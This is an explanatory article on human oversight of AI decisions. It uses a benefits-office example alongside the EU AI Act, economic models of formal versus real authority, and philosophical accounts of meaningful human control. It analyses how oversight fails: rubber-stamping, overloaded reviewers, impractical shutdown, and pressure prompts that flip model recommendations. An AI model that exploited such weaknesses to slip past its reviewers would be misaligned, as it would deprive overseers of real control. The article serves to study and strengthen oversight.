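# Human oversight of AI decisions: when control over AI lets people authorise or limit its use

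## What it means to authorise or limit an AI decision

Human oversight of AI means watching an AI system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Organisations use AI to sort job applications, read medical scans, score borrowers and settle claims for public benefits, and lawmakers increasingly want a person to stay in charge of the outcome. The EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee every system it classes as high-risk. The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader demand after a cyber attack on the country's benefits department in November 2026 that appeared to involve AI tools, saying that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026).

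Demands for human oversight of AI rest on the argument that AI stays within acceptable bounds as long as humans control it, because whoever controls a system can authorise its decisions, refuse them or shut it down. How far this is true depends on what authorising and refusing involve in everyday work.

A benefits office might use an AI system to decide 2,000 claims a day. If the system gets 5% of them wrong, 100 people a day either miss money they are owed or get money they are not. One of five reviewers must approve each decision before it goes out. With six working hours each, the reviewers have 54 seconds per case to open the claim, read it, look at the system's answer and sign. Each reviewer handles 400 cases a day, and nothing on the screen shows which of them, about 20, the system got wrong.

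### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law developed the definition together. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Several people or organisations often share the work. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

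Oversight must be deliberate, so a clerk who happens to notice an odd refusal on a colleague's desk is not an overseer, even if the claimant benefits. An overseer is someone the organisation has assigned to the job and, on this account, trained for it. Oversight must also be effective, which excludes more cases. A fall in the number of wronged claimants would be evidence that oversight works, but the presence of five reviewers at their desks all day is not.

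Gaube and colleagues set out three ways for oversight to be effective, each more demanding than the last. In handover, people take over the cases that the system cannot handle. In error detection, they catch some of its mistakes, which in the benefits office means some of the 100 wrong decisions. In synergy, people correct the wrong decisions and leave the right ones alone, so that people and system together do better than either would separately. This is hard because reviewers can also overturn right decisions. The system gets 1,900 claims right each day, and reviewers who overturned just one in 19 of those would create 100 new errors, as many as the system made.

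### Authorising, limiting, overriding and stopping

People often use the word "control" for several different powers. Authorising a decision means giving permission it needs to take effect, as the five reviewers do when they sign. A limit restricts what a system may do, or what anyone may use it for, and has to come from someone entitled to set it. The head of the office might confine the system to housing claims. The system's developer (the company that built it) might forbid its deployer (the office using it) to search for fraud suspects with it. Overriding is narrower, since a reviewer cancels or replaces only one decision. Stopping halts the whole system.

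The AI Act also separates some of these powers. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the Act's text as it stood in July 2026. Under that text, overseers of a high-risk system must be able to decide against using it in a given situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. The Article does not generally require prior approval, but it does for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Even this rule has exceptions for police and border authorities.

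The power to stop an AI system is often the hardest to use, even though it looks like the strongest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down and still have no acceptable way to carry on an essential service afterwards. If the benefits office switched its system off tonight, 2,000 claims would still arrive tomorrow, and the five reviewers would have 54 seconds to decide each one from scratch.

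### Approving, watching and setting rules

A person who takes part in an AI system's work is usually called the "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the human is there to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the human's responses are used as training material. Someone who promises a human in the loop could mean any of these roles.

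Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify the person's role by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision takes effect, the person is a gate. The five reviewers are gates, since a claim cannot proceed without a signature. If the decision takes effect anyway, and the person can only change or block it, the person is a switch. An older and influential scale of automation treats this difference as just another step, from level five, where the computer acts if the human approves, to level six, where it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux regard this as a change of kind. A reviewer's illness causes a backlog at level five but lets errors through at level six.

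A person can also set the rules beforehand, without being present when the system runs. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for the driver to correct but whose sensitivity someone can adjust in advance. They count this as human involvement only if people can look at how the system behaves and revise the rule; otherwise, the choice is just part of the design. The benefits office might set a rule that the system may never refuse a claim from someone without a fixed address. That rule would apply to every such claim, provided that the software enforces it.

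Each position has a weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of oversight, and one that becomes routine signing when the volume is high. Watching for exceptions is more efficient, but people become less vigilant over time. People who set objectives and review overall performance can cover any number of cases, but they are late to learn of harm to any one person.

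Suppose the benefits office's reviewers stop approving every claim and examine 200 a day instead. They would then have nine minutes for each, enough to read a file properly. But if they picked the 200 at random, they would see only about 10 of the 100 wrong decisions, and the rest would go out unreviewed. To catch more wrong decisions, they would need a way to tell in advance which claims are doubtful.

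A person who must click "approve" before each decision takes effect is a gate, but Baum and Laux argue that this person provides no oversight if they click without real judgement. The office's reviewers are supposed to be both gates and overseers. Decisions need their signature, but they oversee a decision only to the extent that they check it before signing.

### Recommending and deciding

An AI's choices can affect people even when no decision takes effect without a signature. In such cases it may be more accurate to say that the AI recommends than that it decides, and officials tend to prefer that description. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, for closer review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports a spokesperson's promise that staff would always make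 the decisions on those cases. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews turn up a payment error, and it worries about the stress that reviews cause people whose claims were correct.

In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled on whether a credit score can itself be a decision. A lender had refused a German woman a loan because of her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The court held that the score was a decision, even though SCHUFA does not lend money, because lenders drew "strongly" on it and a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Nathan Genicot welcomes the ruling in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) but sees an awkward consequence. The same score counts as a decision when one bank relies on it alone and as information when another bank weighs it with other factors, and the agency cannot know beforehand how a bank will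 use it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes a similar case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises deployers to treat the system as if it were operating autonomously.

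Whether a system recommends or decides depends largely on what people do with its output. This is hard to measure, because the rate at which reviewers agree with the system doesn't show whether they catch its mistakes. In the benefits office, flawless reviewers would approve 1,900 of the 2,000 claims and refuse the 100 that the system got wrong, an agreement rate of 95%. Reviewers who refused 100 claims at random would also agree 95% of the time, but would catch only about five of the mistakes. Only a rate close to 100%, day after day, would clearly indicate rubber-stamping, which means approving recommendations without examining whether they are right.

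The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looks instead at the reviewer's part in the decision. Under the draft guidance in its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a decision about a person is "solely automated" unless a human is meaningfully involved in it. That human should review the decision while it can still change, have the authority and discretion to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant facts into account. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. It is doubtful that anyone could do all that 400 times a day at 54 seconds a time. The nine-minute arrangement would do no better, because it leaves 1,800 claims a day with no human involvement.

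The ICO accepts, within narrow limits, that a rule people set in advance can count as their decision. If a shop decides which payment cards to take and a machine rejects the others, the shop made the decision. But if a system assesses someone's history and behaviour to reach a verdict on them, the system is making a decision, and the fact that people designed it does not count as human involvement. By that standard, a rule refusing every claim that arrives after a deadline would be the office's own decision, applied to each late claim, while an instruction to refuse claims that resemble past fraud would leave the decision to the system.

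### The argument in five premises

With these distinctions in place, the argument for human control can be set out in full:

1. People hold the right and the technical means to permit an AI system's decisions, to refuse them, or to stop the system.
2. They can tell which decisions to refuse.
3. They are free to refuse, and willing to.
4. What they refuse does not happen, even when others run the system.
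5. All this lasts as the use of AI grows and AI improves.

Therefore, AI operates only as people authorise.

In the benefits office, the first premise concerns the signature and the off switch. The second is about whether a reviewer can find the 20 wrong cases among 400, and the third is about whether a manager will complain to a reviewer who sends back 20 cases every day. The fourth matters most to the developer, whose ban on searching for fraud suspects has little effect if the office can ignore it unnoticed. The fifth concerns future changes. The office might have 4,000 claims a day next year and the same five reviewers, which would leave 27 seconds a case. Or the system might improve so much that the reviewers stop expecting to find mistakes.

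The conclusion needs all five, and it can hold in some places while failing in others. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stress that it always depends on who has it and at what level. The reviewers could lose control over individual claims while the minister keeps control over whether the office uses AI at all, so a statement that "humans" are in control may be true only of the minister.

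The argument is appealing partly because its first premise is usually true and easy to check. An auditor can find the approve button, read the contract and confirm that the off switch works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts building the systems, supplying their infrastructure, writing the laws and authorising deployment among people's important means of control. The argument is also reassuring. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the complaint that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea", as though having a human look things over removed any need to worry about the AI. The argument can also save an organisation trouble. The EDPS warns that organisations may put less effort into testing a system because they expect people to catch its mistakes.

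But the conclusion does not follow from the first premise. Suppose that every reviewer in the benefits office signs all 400 cases without reading them. They still have the button and the right to refuse, yet all 100 wrong decisions go out with a human signature. The conclusion is true in a thin sense, because a person authorised everything the system did. But people who found the argument comforting took it to mean that someone in a position to notice a wrong refusal had looked at it and could have held it back.

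According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, human intervention can keep a system safe only if people know enough to see that something is wrong, have time to act on it, and have a practical way to halt or restrict what the system is doing. Only the last of these belongs to the first premise, and some offices have had it without the others. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

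Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, and in the EDPS's account they had the power and the understanding to overrule them. Many processed the notices without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Economists who study organisations would say these employees had formal authority (the recognised right to decide) but not real authority (effective control over what gets decided).

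## The right to decide and actual control over the decision

The gap between formal and real authority is much older than AI. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors but limited control over what the directors do, and a president controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives both examples and builds a mathematical model to explain them. The model is a good test of the first premise of the argument for human control, that people hold the right and the means to refuse, because someone in the model can hold that right, use it sensibly, and still decide very little.

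### A superior who may overrule and a subordinate who proposes

The model has two people. Suppose one is a chief executive, who has the final say over which new product a division will build, and the other is the division's manager, who proposes one. At the start, all the candidate products look alike to both of them. One would be best for the executive, but another might suit the manager better because it would help the manager's career or take less work. At least one would be a disaster, and building nothing is worth zero.

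Both people then investigate, and each learns either exactly what every product is worth or nothing. More effort raises the chance of success, but each further increase is harder to achieve. A manager who learns the values proposes their own favourite, while one who learns nothing admits it, because a product chosen at random might be the disastrous one.

An executive who has learned what each product is worth picks the one that is best for the executive, whatever the manager proposed. An executive who has learned nothing could pick blindly, but that has a negative value on average, while building nothing has a value of zero. Approving the manager's proposal is better than either, because the manager knows the products and, the model assumes, has interests that partly overlap with the executive's. The uninformed executive therefore approves it, knowing that the manager chose it for the manager's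 own reasons. The manager then has real authority, and the executive has only formal authority.

The superior's expected payoff is

E·B + (1−E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where:

- B is what the superior gains from the superior's own favourite project.
- E is the probability that the superior becomes informed.
- e is the probability that the subordinate becomes informed.
- α (alpha) is the share of B that the superior gets, on average, from the subordinate's favourite project. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher α means that the two people's interests are closer.
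- g(E) is the cost of the effort that the superior needs to reach E.

The first term covers cases in which the superior knows enough to choose, and the second covers cases in which only the subordinate does. If neither knows enough, they take no action and nobody gains.

Let B be 100, α be 0.6 and e be 0.9. A superior who is informed 10% of the time makes the choice in those cases. In another 81% (0.9 × 0.9), the subordinate's proposal goes through, and in the remaining 9% neither knows enough to act. The superior's payoff, before the cost of effort, is 10 + 48.6 = 58.6. If the superior has the same formal authority but is informed half the time, the subordinate effectively decides only 45% of cases and the superior's payoff rises to 77.

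A superior might still settle for 10%, because becoming informed takes effort and a competent subordinate makes that effort less worthwhile. In this example, each extra percentage point of E adds (1 − αe)·B/100, or 0.46, to the payoff. Without a subordinate, it would add 1. If the subordinate's interests were closer to the superior's, with α at 0.9, it would add only 0.19. People therefore have least reason to check the subordinates who are most capable and whose aims are closest to their own.

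Checking can also discourage the manager from investigating. A manager who is often overruled has less reason to investigate, so e falls as E rises. Much of Aghion and Tirole's paper is about this trade-off between control and initiative. The figures above leave it out because they hold e at 0.9.

The right to refuse can be useful even to someone who knows nothing. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a footnote that their result depends on the payoffs. If one of the projects the subordinate might propose would harm the superior, an uninformed superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces evidence that rules that project out. In the benefits office, reviewers might refuse to sign any rejection that arrives without the payslip or bank statement it is based on. This only works if the reviewers can verify the evidence themselves.

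Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested the model in a laboratory with 504 participants, most of them students. In the main version, each pair of players chose one of 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid each player 10 points. Among the 35 face-down cards, each player had one best card, which paid that player 40 points and the other player 20 or 35. The other 33 paid nothing, so a blind pick was worth about 2 points on average. Players could pay for a chance to see all the cards. Superiors with the final say followed the other player's recommendation 94% of the time when they had not seen the cards, and always chose their own best card when they had.

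Both results match the model's predictions, but players with the final say paid for a better chance of seeing the cards than it predicted. In one version, the model predicted that superiors would choose a 55% chance, and they chose one about 10 points higher. Having formal authority seems to make people more eager to gather information, which is encouraging for human oversight. Still, these players earned money from every choice and made their choices one at a time, usually ten in a session, whereas the benefits office's reviewers sign 400 decisions a day.

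### What moves real authority downwards

Several conditions give subordinates more real authority without changing who holds formal authority. The most obvious is overload. The more closely a superior examines one subordinate's work, the harder it becomes to examine another's. Suppose that the superior's disutility from effort is 50 times the square of their total effort, with B, α and e as before. A superior with one subordinate would choose to be informed 46% of the time. A superior with five would be informed about each of them 9% of the time, and the subordinates would decide 82% of cases.

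The model implies that a well-run firm deliberately overloads its managers, because subordinates have more reason to show initiative when their boss is too busy to interfere. This reasoning does not apply to an AI system, because its proposals do not improve when the reviewer is too busy to interfere.

Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who can start checking a project only after receiving the proposal, when any delay shortens the project's useful life. Ignoring interest rates, the superior should approve without checking if the initial rate at which checking yields an answer, multiplied by the project's useful life, is no more than α/(1−α). When α is 0.6, this threshold is 1.5. If checking starts with about a one in ten chance per day of settling the matter, the superior should check a project that will last 30 days (0.1 × 30 = 3) but immediately approve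 one that will last ten (0.1 × 10 = 1). When α is 0.9, the threshold is 9, and the superior should approve both without checking.

Adding superiors may not help. If several people share the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to investigate and may count on the others to do it. Total checking can then fall, although it can also rise if checking quickly gets harder the more one person does. The AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match would do little good if each assumed the other had checked properly.

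Paying subordinates by results also gives them more real authority, since they propose projects more often and the superior has less reason to check. Some superiors accept subordinates' choices on minor matters to build a reputation for intervening only on important ones. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because such a superior knows the better choice and decides not to insist on it.

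A superior's control also depends on when they can intervene. A superior whose approval must come first (a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms) can refuse a proposal before anyone acts on it, while one who can only step in afterwards (a switch) has to bear the cost of undoing what has already started. If undoing a decision costs 50, it is worth reversing one that loses 200 but not one that loses 20. A right to reverse decisions therefore gives real control over large mistakes but may give none over small ones, even if there are many of them.

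### A human working beside an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapted the model to AI. In this version, an AI system investigates the projects instead of the superior, at no extra cost. It learns their values with probability E, which measures its reliability, and when it succeeds, it picks the project that is best for the superior. A human agent also investigates, which takes effort, and prefers a different project. The superior's main choice is whether to give the human or the AI the final say.

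Let b be what the human gains from their favourite project, and let β be the share of b they gain from the superior's favourite. The human keeps adding effort until the benefit of a little more no longer outweighs the burden. If the human has the final say, that benefit is (1 − Eβ)·b. If the AI has it, the benefit is (1 − E)·b, because the human's findings count only when the AI has none.

Suppose the burden of effort e is g(e) = e²/2, so the marginal burden is e, and let b = 1 and β = 0.5. The human's effort, which is also their chance of becoming informed, is then 1 − 0.5E if they have the final say and 1 − E if they don't.

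| Who has the final say | Human effort when E = 0.5 | Human effort when E = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The human | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| The AI | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The human's effort falls in both rows because a more reliable AI is more often there to fall back on. It falls much less when the human has the final say, since a human who knows the projects can then always choose their own favourite. When the AI is very reliable, formal authority keeps the human informed 55% of the time instead of 10%.

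A better AI can make the superior worse off. Suppose that the AI has the final say, B is 100, and the human's favourite is just as good for the superior as the superior's own. The superior's payoff is 84 if the AI is informed 20% of the time, but only 75 if it is informed 50% of the time, because the human's effort falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes do best to limit its AI's reliability, or even to use an AI whose choices the human dislikes, so that the human keeps putting in effort.

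In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found some evidence that people make less effort when the AI advising them is more accurate. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge job applications, and they always made the final decision. He told those who received AI recommendations how accurate the AI was. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time spent less time on each application than those whose AI was right 75% of the time, and their judgements were less accurate. The gap in accuracy was clear only on a ten-point scale that took the recruiters' confidence into account, and was weaker on a simple count of right and wrong decisions. Both groups did better on average than recruiters with no AI.

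In Athey and colleagues' model, the AI takes over the superior's investigation, and the human is the subordinate whose effort declines. The benefits office looks more like the reverse, where the system proposes decisions and reviewers may overrule it. But treating the system as the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model is an interpretation, since they were writing about people. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) interprets the model differently, associating real authority with the human worker, who has contextual judgement, even though the AI may have better information.

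Treating AI as the subordinate also changes what the symbols mean. An AI system has no career to advance, and α has to cover its mistakes as well as any difference in aims. Suppose the benefits office's system always proposes something, so e is 1, and a right decision is worth 100 and a wrong one nothing. The system gets 95% of claims right, so α is 0.95. If the reviewers became informed about 50% of claims instead of 10%, the average payoff per claim would rise by only 2 points, compared with 18.4 in the earlier example. Those 2 points would mean 40 fewer people a day getting the wrong decision, though an office that looked only at the average would see little reason to pay for the improvement.

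### Control through the choice of options

In both models, anyone who becomes informed learns about every option, but real decision-makers often see only the options that someone or something else has selected. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out that whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives people see can shape a decision without any right to approve it. For example, the screen in the benefits office might offer a reviewer two buttons, to refuse a claim or refer it to the fraud team, when the right thing to do is to phone the claimant about a missing payslip. The reviewer could consider both buttons carefully and never think of phoning.

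Caveats can also disappear before a recommendation reaches the person who must approve it. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, imagines an analysis that favours one option with moderate confidence, provided that demand holds up and a certain supplier remains available. After several rounds of summarising, an executive may read only that this option is the best. Even if each person or system shortened the analysis reasonably, the executive does not know what the recommendation depends on. Hill notes that this problem existed before AI, but AI can produce more summaries, faster, and make them look complete. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens.

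There is more evidence on how a developer's training narrows what an AI system will recommend. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) uses the title phrase for the range of recommendations a system can realistically produce in a given situation after its developer has trained it towards values such as safety and honesty. Customers can shift the recommendations within this range by changing their instructions, but they cannot widen it.

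Park defines the range by how far the system's recommendations can move from their usual pattern, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. A strong initial preference is much harder to reverse. If a system normally recommends one of two options 90% of the time, the distance to even odds is 0.51, compared with 1.61 if it normally does so 99% of the time.

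To test this, Park gave four language models 20 business dilemmas. In one, tests at a food factory show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either halt production or carry on and monitor the levels. Park then added pressure towards the less cautious option, such as a looming bankruptcy, and looked at the cases where a model had at first favoured caution. The pressure reversed the usual recommendation of Meta's Llama model in 20 of 30 cases before this kind of training, but in only 5 of 57 afterwards. It reversed the recommendation of OpenAI's GPT in 15 of 60 cases and that of Anthropic's Claude in 1 of 60.

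The training also changed whose interests the model put first. When Park had the two Llama versions rank five groups by priority, the version without the training put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. The trained version put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42% of the time. A company that relied on the trained model's rankings would adopt priorities it had not chosen and might not know about.

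These results don't show that developers control their customers' decisions. Park used small models and short prompts, and no managers took part in the experiment. The pressure always pushed towards the less cautious option, so many customers would probably want some of this rigidity. A manager who knows about both options can keep the food factory running whatever the model recommends. The developer gains real authority only when managers depend on the recommendation or never hear of the alternative. Park calls this "stacked delegation" because the manager delegates judgement to a system whose limits an outside company has already set.

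### When the AI's aims match the superior's

Rubber-stamping may be harmless if the AI's aims match those of the person who signs. Aghion and Tirole's model partly supports this. If α is 1 and the subordinate is always informed, the superior gets the full value of B with or without checking, so any effort on checking is wasted.

When reviewers approve everything, any good results come entirely from the match between the system's aims and people's aims. The right to refuse, on which the argument for human control depends, contributes nothing to those results. If an update changed the system's aims for the worse, the reviewers would approve the worse decisions too.

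The superior also needs to know that the aims match. In the model, everyone knows α from the start. In a real office, people would have to check a fair number of decisions to estimate it before they could justify leaving others unchecked. They would also have to estimate it again whenever the system or the claims changed.

An AI system that shares its superior's aims can still make mistakes. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who knows nothing says so rather than guessing, and in Fehr and colleagues' experiment, subordinates who had not seen the cards recommended the safe one at least 95% of the time. An AI system might instead answer every case, even when it has too little information. Suppose a system shares the superior's aims exactly and finds the best project, worth 100, 90% of the time. If it proposes nothing in the other 10% of cases, a superior who approves everything gets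 90 on average. If it proposes a harmful project worth −500 in those cases, the average falls to 40.

### What the models leave out

These models describe a single decision in which α and the effort of checking are fixed, but real authority can shift over time. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that most classic theories of authority predate modern AI, and proposes adjusting how much an organisation delegates to an AI system as evidence about the system comes in. Reviewers may also change, for instance by losing the skill to judge claims themselves.

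Aghion and Tirole also assume that the person who may overrule a proposal gains from a better choice. This is true of a business owner but much less so of a hired reviewer. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work through the case alone. Suppose a reviewer gains 10 points for a right decision and loses 10 for a wrong one. If the reviewer would be right 98% of the time and the AI 95%, working through the case earns the reviewer an average of only 0.6 points more than accepting the AI's answer. A rational reviewer who values the saved time and concentration at more than 0.6 points will therefore accept the AI's answer, even though the reviewer's own answer is more likely to be right.

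*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about workers who choose whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. These workers have no automation bias, but checking is worth less to them when the AI makes fewer mistakes. A tiny difference in a worker's ability to check can also determine whether they do every task themselves or give every task to AI. A worker's sensible choice may leave the employer worse off, because the two bear different losses when something goes wrong.

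The models include payoffs only for the superior, the subordinate, the worker or the employer, and leave out the people affected by the decision. When the benefits office wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant goes without the money, but the calculations do not include that loss. An office could therefore do the amount of checking that is best for itself and still leave claimants with far less protection than they would choose.

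## What philosophers and lawmakers require of human oversight

The economic models are about how much checking is worth to the person who does it. Philosophers and lawmakers usually start from the people a wrong decision would harm, and ask what an overseer needs, besides the right to intervene, to protect them.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only with all of the following:

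- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: the overseer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

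A stop button that doesn't work gives no causal power, and neither does an objection that the organisation routinely ignores. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". An unattractive option still gives causal power, as when a worker foolishly stops a whole production line for fun.

Epistemic access does not require perfect knowledge. A reviewer in the benefits office must know enough about the claim to see that a refusal is wrong, but need not know how the system calculates its answers. Even someone who is well informed and willing can lack self-control. A person watching a fleet of driverless cars lacks it in this sense if the task is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

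Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, and that an effective overseer also needs fitting intentions. Their example is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overturns its high rankings of applicants of colour. This person is fully responsible for the results but useless as a safeguard. An organisation therefore cannot show that people are safer just by finding someone to hold responsible.

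All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues do not say how much, so their account is more useful for identifying what an arrangement lacks than for certifying that it is good enough.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over the use of lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one and suggested that it could also apply to civilian technology such as driverless cars.

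Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and recognise that they ought to go out, but still be unable to, because their decision process does not respond well enough to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea from a single mind to a whole system of people and machines, and set two necessary conditions for control.

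Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call one of these conditions tracking. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is whether the system would have acted differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. A system can fail this test despite a good record. They describe an image classifier that sorted new photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but did so by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A benefits system might likewise refuse the right claims all year because of a quirk in how one branch scans its forms, then make mistakes when the branch buys a new scanner.

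The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs, operates or deploys the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Even though nobody intends harm, the weapon is outside meaningful human control because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

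An organisation cannot satisfy tracing just by naming someone. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Declaring the safety driver responsible would not have been enough, because the driver would also have needed suitable training and a workable way to act on that responsibility.

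Kozlovski's main criticism is about the role of reasons, which do not always favour one option. Suppose the benefits office can afford one more emergency grant, and two families have different needs, neither of which outweighs the other. It is unclear what a system that tracks reasons ought to do, or how the person responsible could justify choosing one family over the other.

### Where the two accounts disagree

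Sterz and colleagues assess a person, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assess a whole arrangement of people, machines and rules, so they reach different conclusions about bad aims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly to blame. Sterz and colleagues would call an overseer with such aims ineffective. The difference is serious for people who receive benefits, because a minister who wanted to save money could use a system under meaningful human control to refuse valid claims.

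The accounts also differ on who has to be in control, and when. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject this as a general requirement, because the people in control may be designers, commanders or legislators who acted much earlier. Sterz and colleagues require one person to meet all four conditions, but not to approve every decision, because they also count adjusting a system's settings as oversight.

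A system that happened to be right every time would give Sterz and colleagues' overseer nothing to correct, but it could still fail the tracking condition, as the wolf classifier did, if it was right for reasons irrelevant to the case.

### Five overseers

Suppose a clerk in the benefits office can override any decision but sees only the claimant's name and the system's answer. The clerk has causal power but no epistemic access, so on Sterz and colleagues' account the clerk is neither effective nor responsible for the mistakes that get through. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that being able to override decisions is not enough for control. But on their account the system could be under control without the clerk, provided that its decisions respond to the reasons behind the benefit rules and someone else, perhaps the head of the office, understands the system and accepts responsibility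 for it.

An expert who has read the whole file but cannot change the result has the opposite problem. External advisers to England's exams regulator, Ofqual, were in a similar position in 2020, when it used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the EDPS notes that the advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Sterz and colleagues would call such experts observers. They could supply the technical understanding that tracing requires, but it would be unfair to hold them responsible for a result they could not change.

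The benefits office reviewer with 54 seconds can press the button but cannot read most of the files, so the problem is a lack of knowledge. Sterz and colleagues say that time pressure can reduce epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power too, for instance if the option to override disappears after a split second. A reviewer might be effective against mistakes that show at a glance, such as a wrong date of birth, but not against a misread employment history.

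Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also ask why the reviewer had so little time. They argue that pilots should check beforehand whether an aircraft's systems will let them do their duty in an emergency. A pilot who doesn't check may be responsible for a collision even if it later became impossible to avoid. If the pilot was not at fault, the designers or others who worked on the aircraft may be responsible. By the same reasoning, whoever set the workload at 400 claims a day would usually be responsible for a mistake that the reviewer had no time to notice.

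A well-informed reviewer whose manager punishes overrides is harder to classify. The button works, so overriding is an unattractive option rather than a pseudo-option. Unless the threat is severe, the reviewer also keeps self-control, because they could override and accept the punishment. The threat probably changes the reviewer's intentions instead. Sterz and colleagues suggest that even requiring a report after each override could discourage people from overriding when they should. On their account, the reviewer is then ineffective but still morally responsible, which is uncomfortable because the reviewer may take the blame for a problem the manager created.

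The account of meaningful human control gives more importance to the manager. If the reviewer sees that a refusal is wrong and signs it anyway, the outcome responds to the manager's wish for speed rather than to the claimant's reasons. Whether the system is under meaningful human control therefore depends on whose reasons are relevant, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about this on moral grounds. They also follow Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that coercive threats can excuse a person. A reviewer who would lose their job for overriding the system might have a better excuse on this account than on Sterz and colleagues'.

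The last case is a manager who sets standing rules and never sees an individual claim. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend this kind of role for people overseeing AI agents, which take so many small actions that approving each one would defeat the purpose of using them. In their proposal, which builds on the concept of meaningful human control, the person in charge writes down what the agent should pursue, what it may and may not do, which values it should apply when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand the matter back to a human. The person then inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions.

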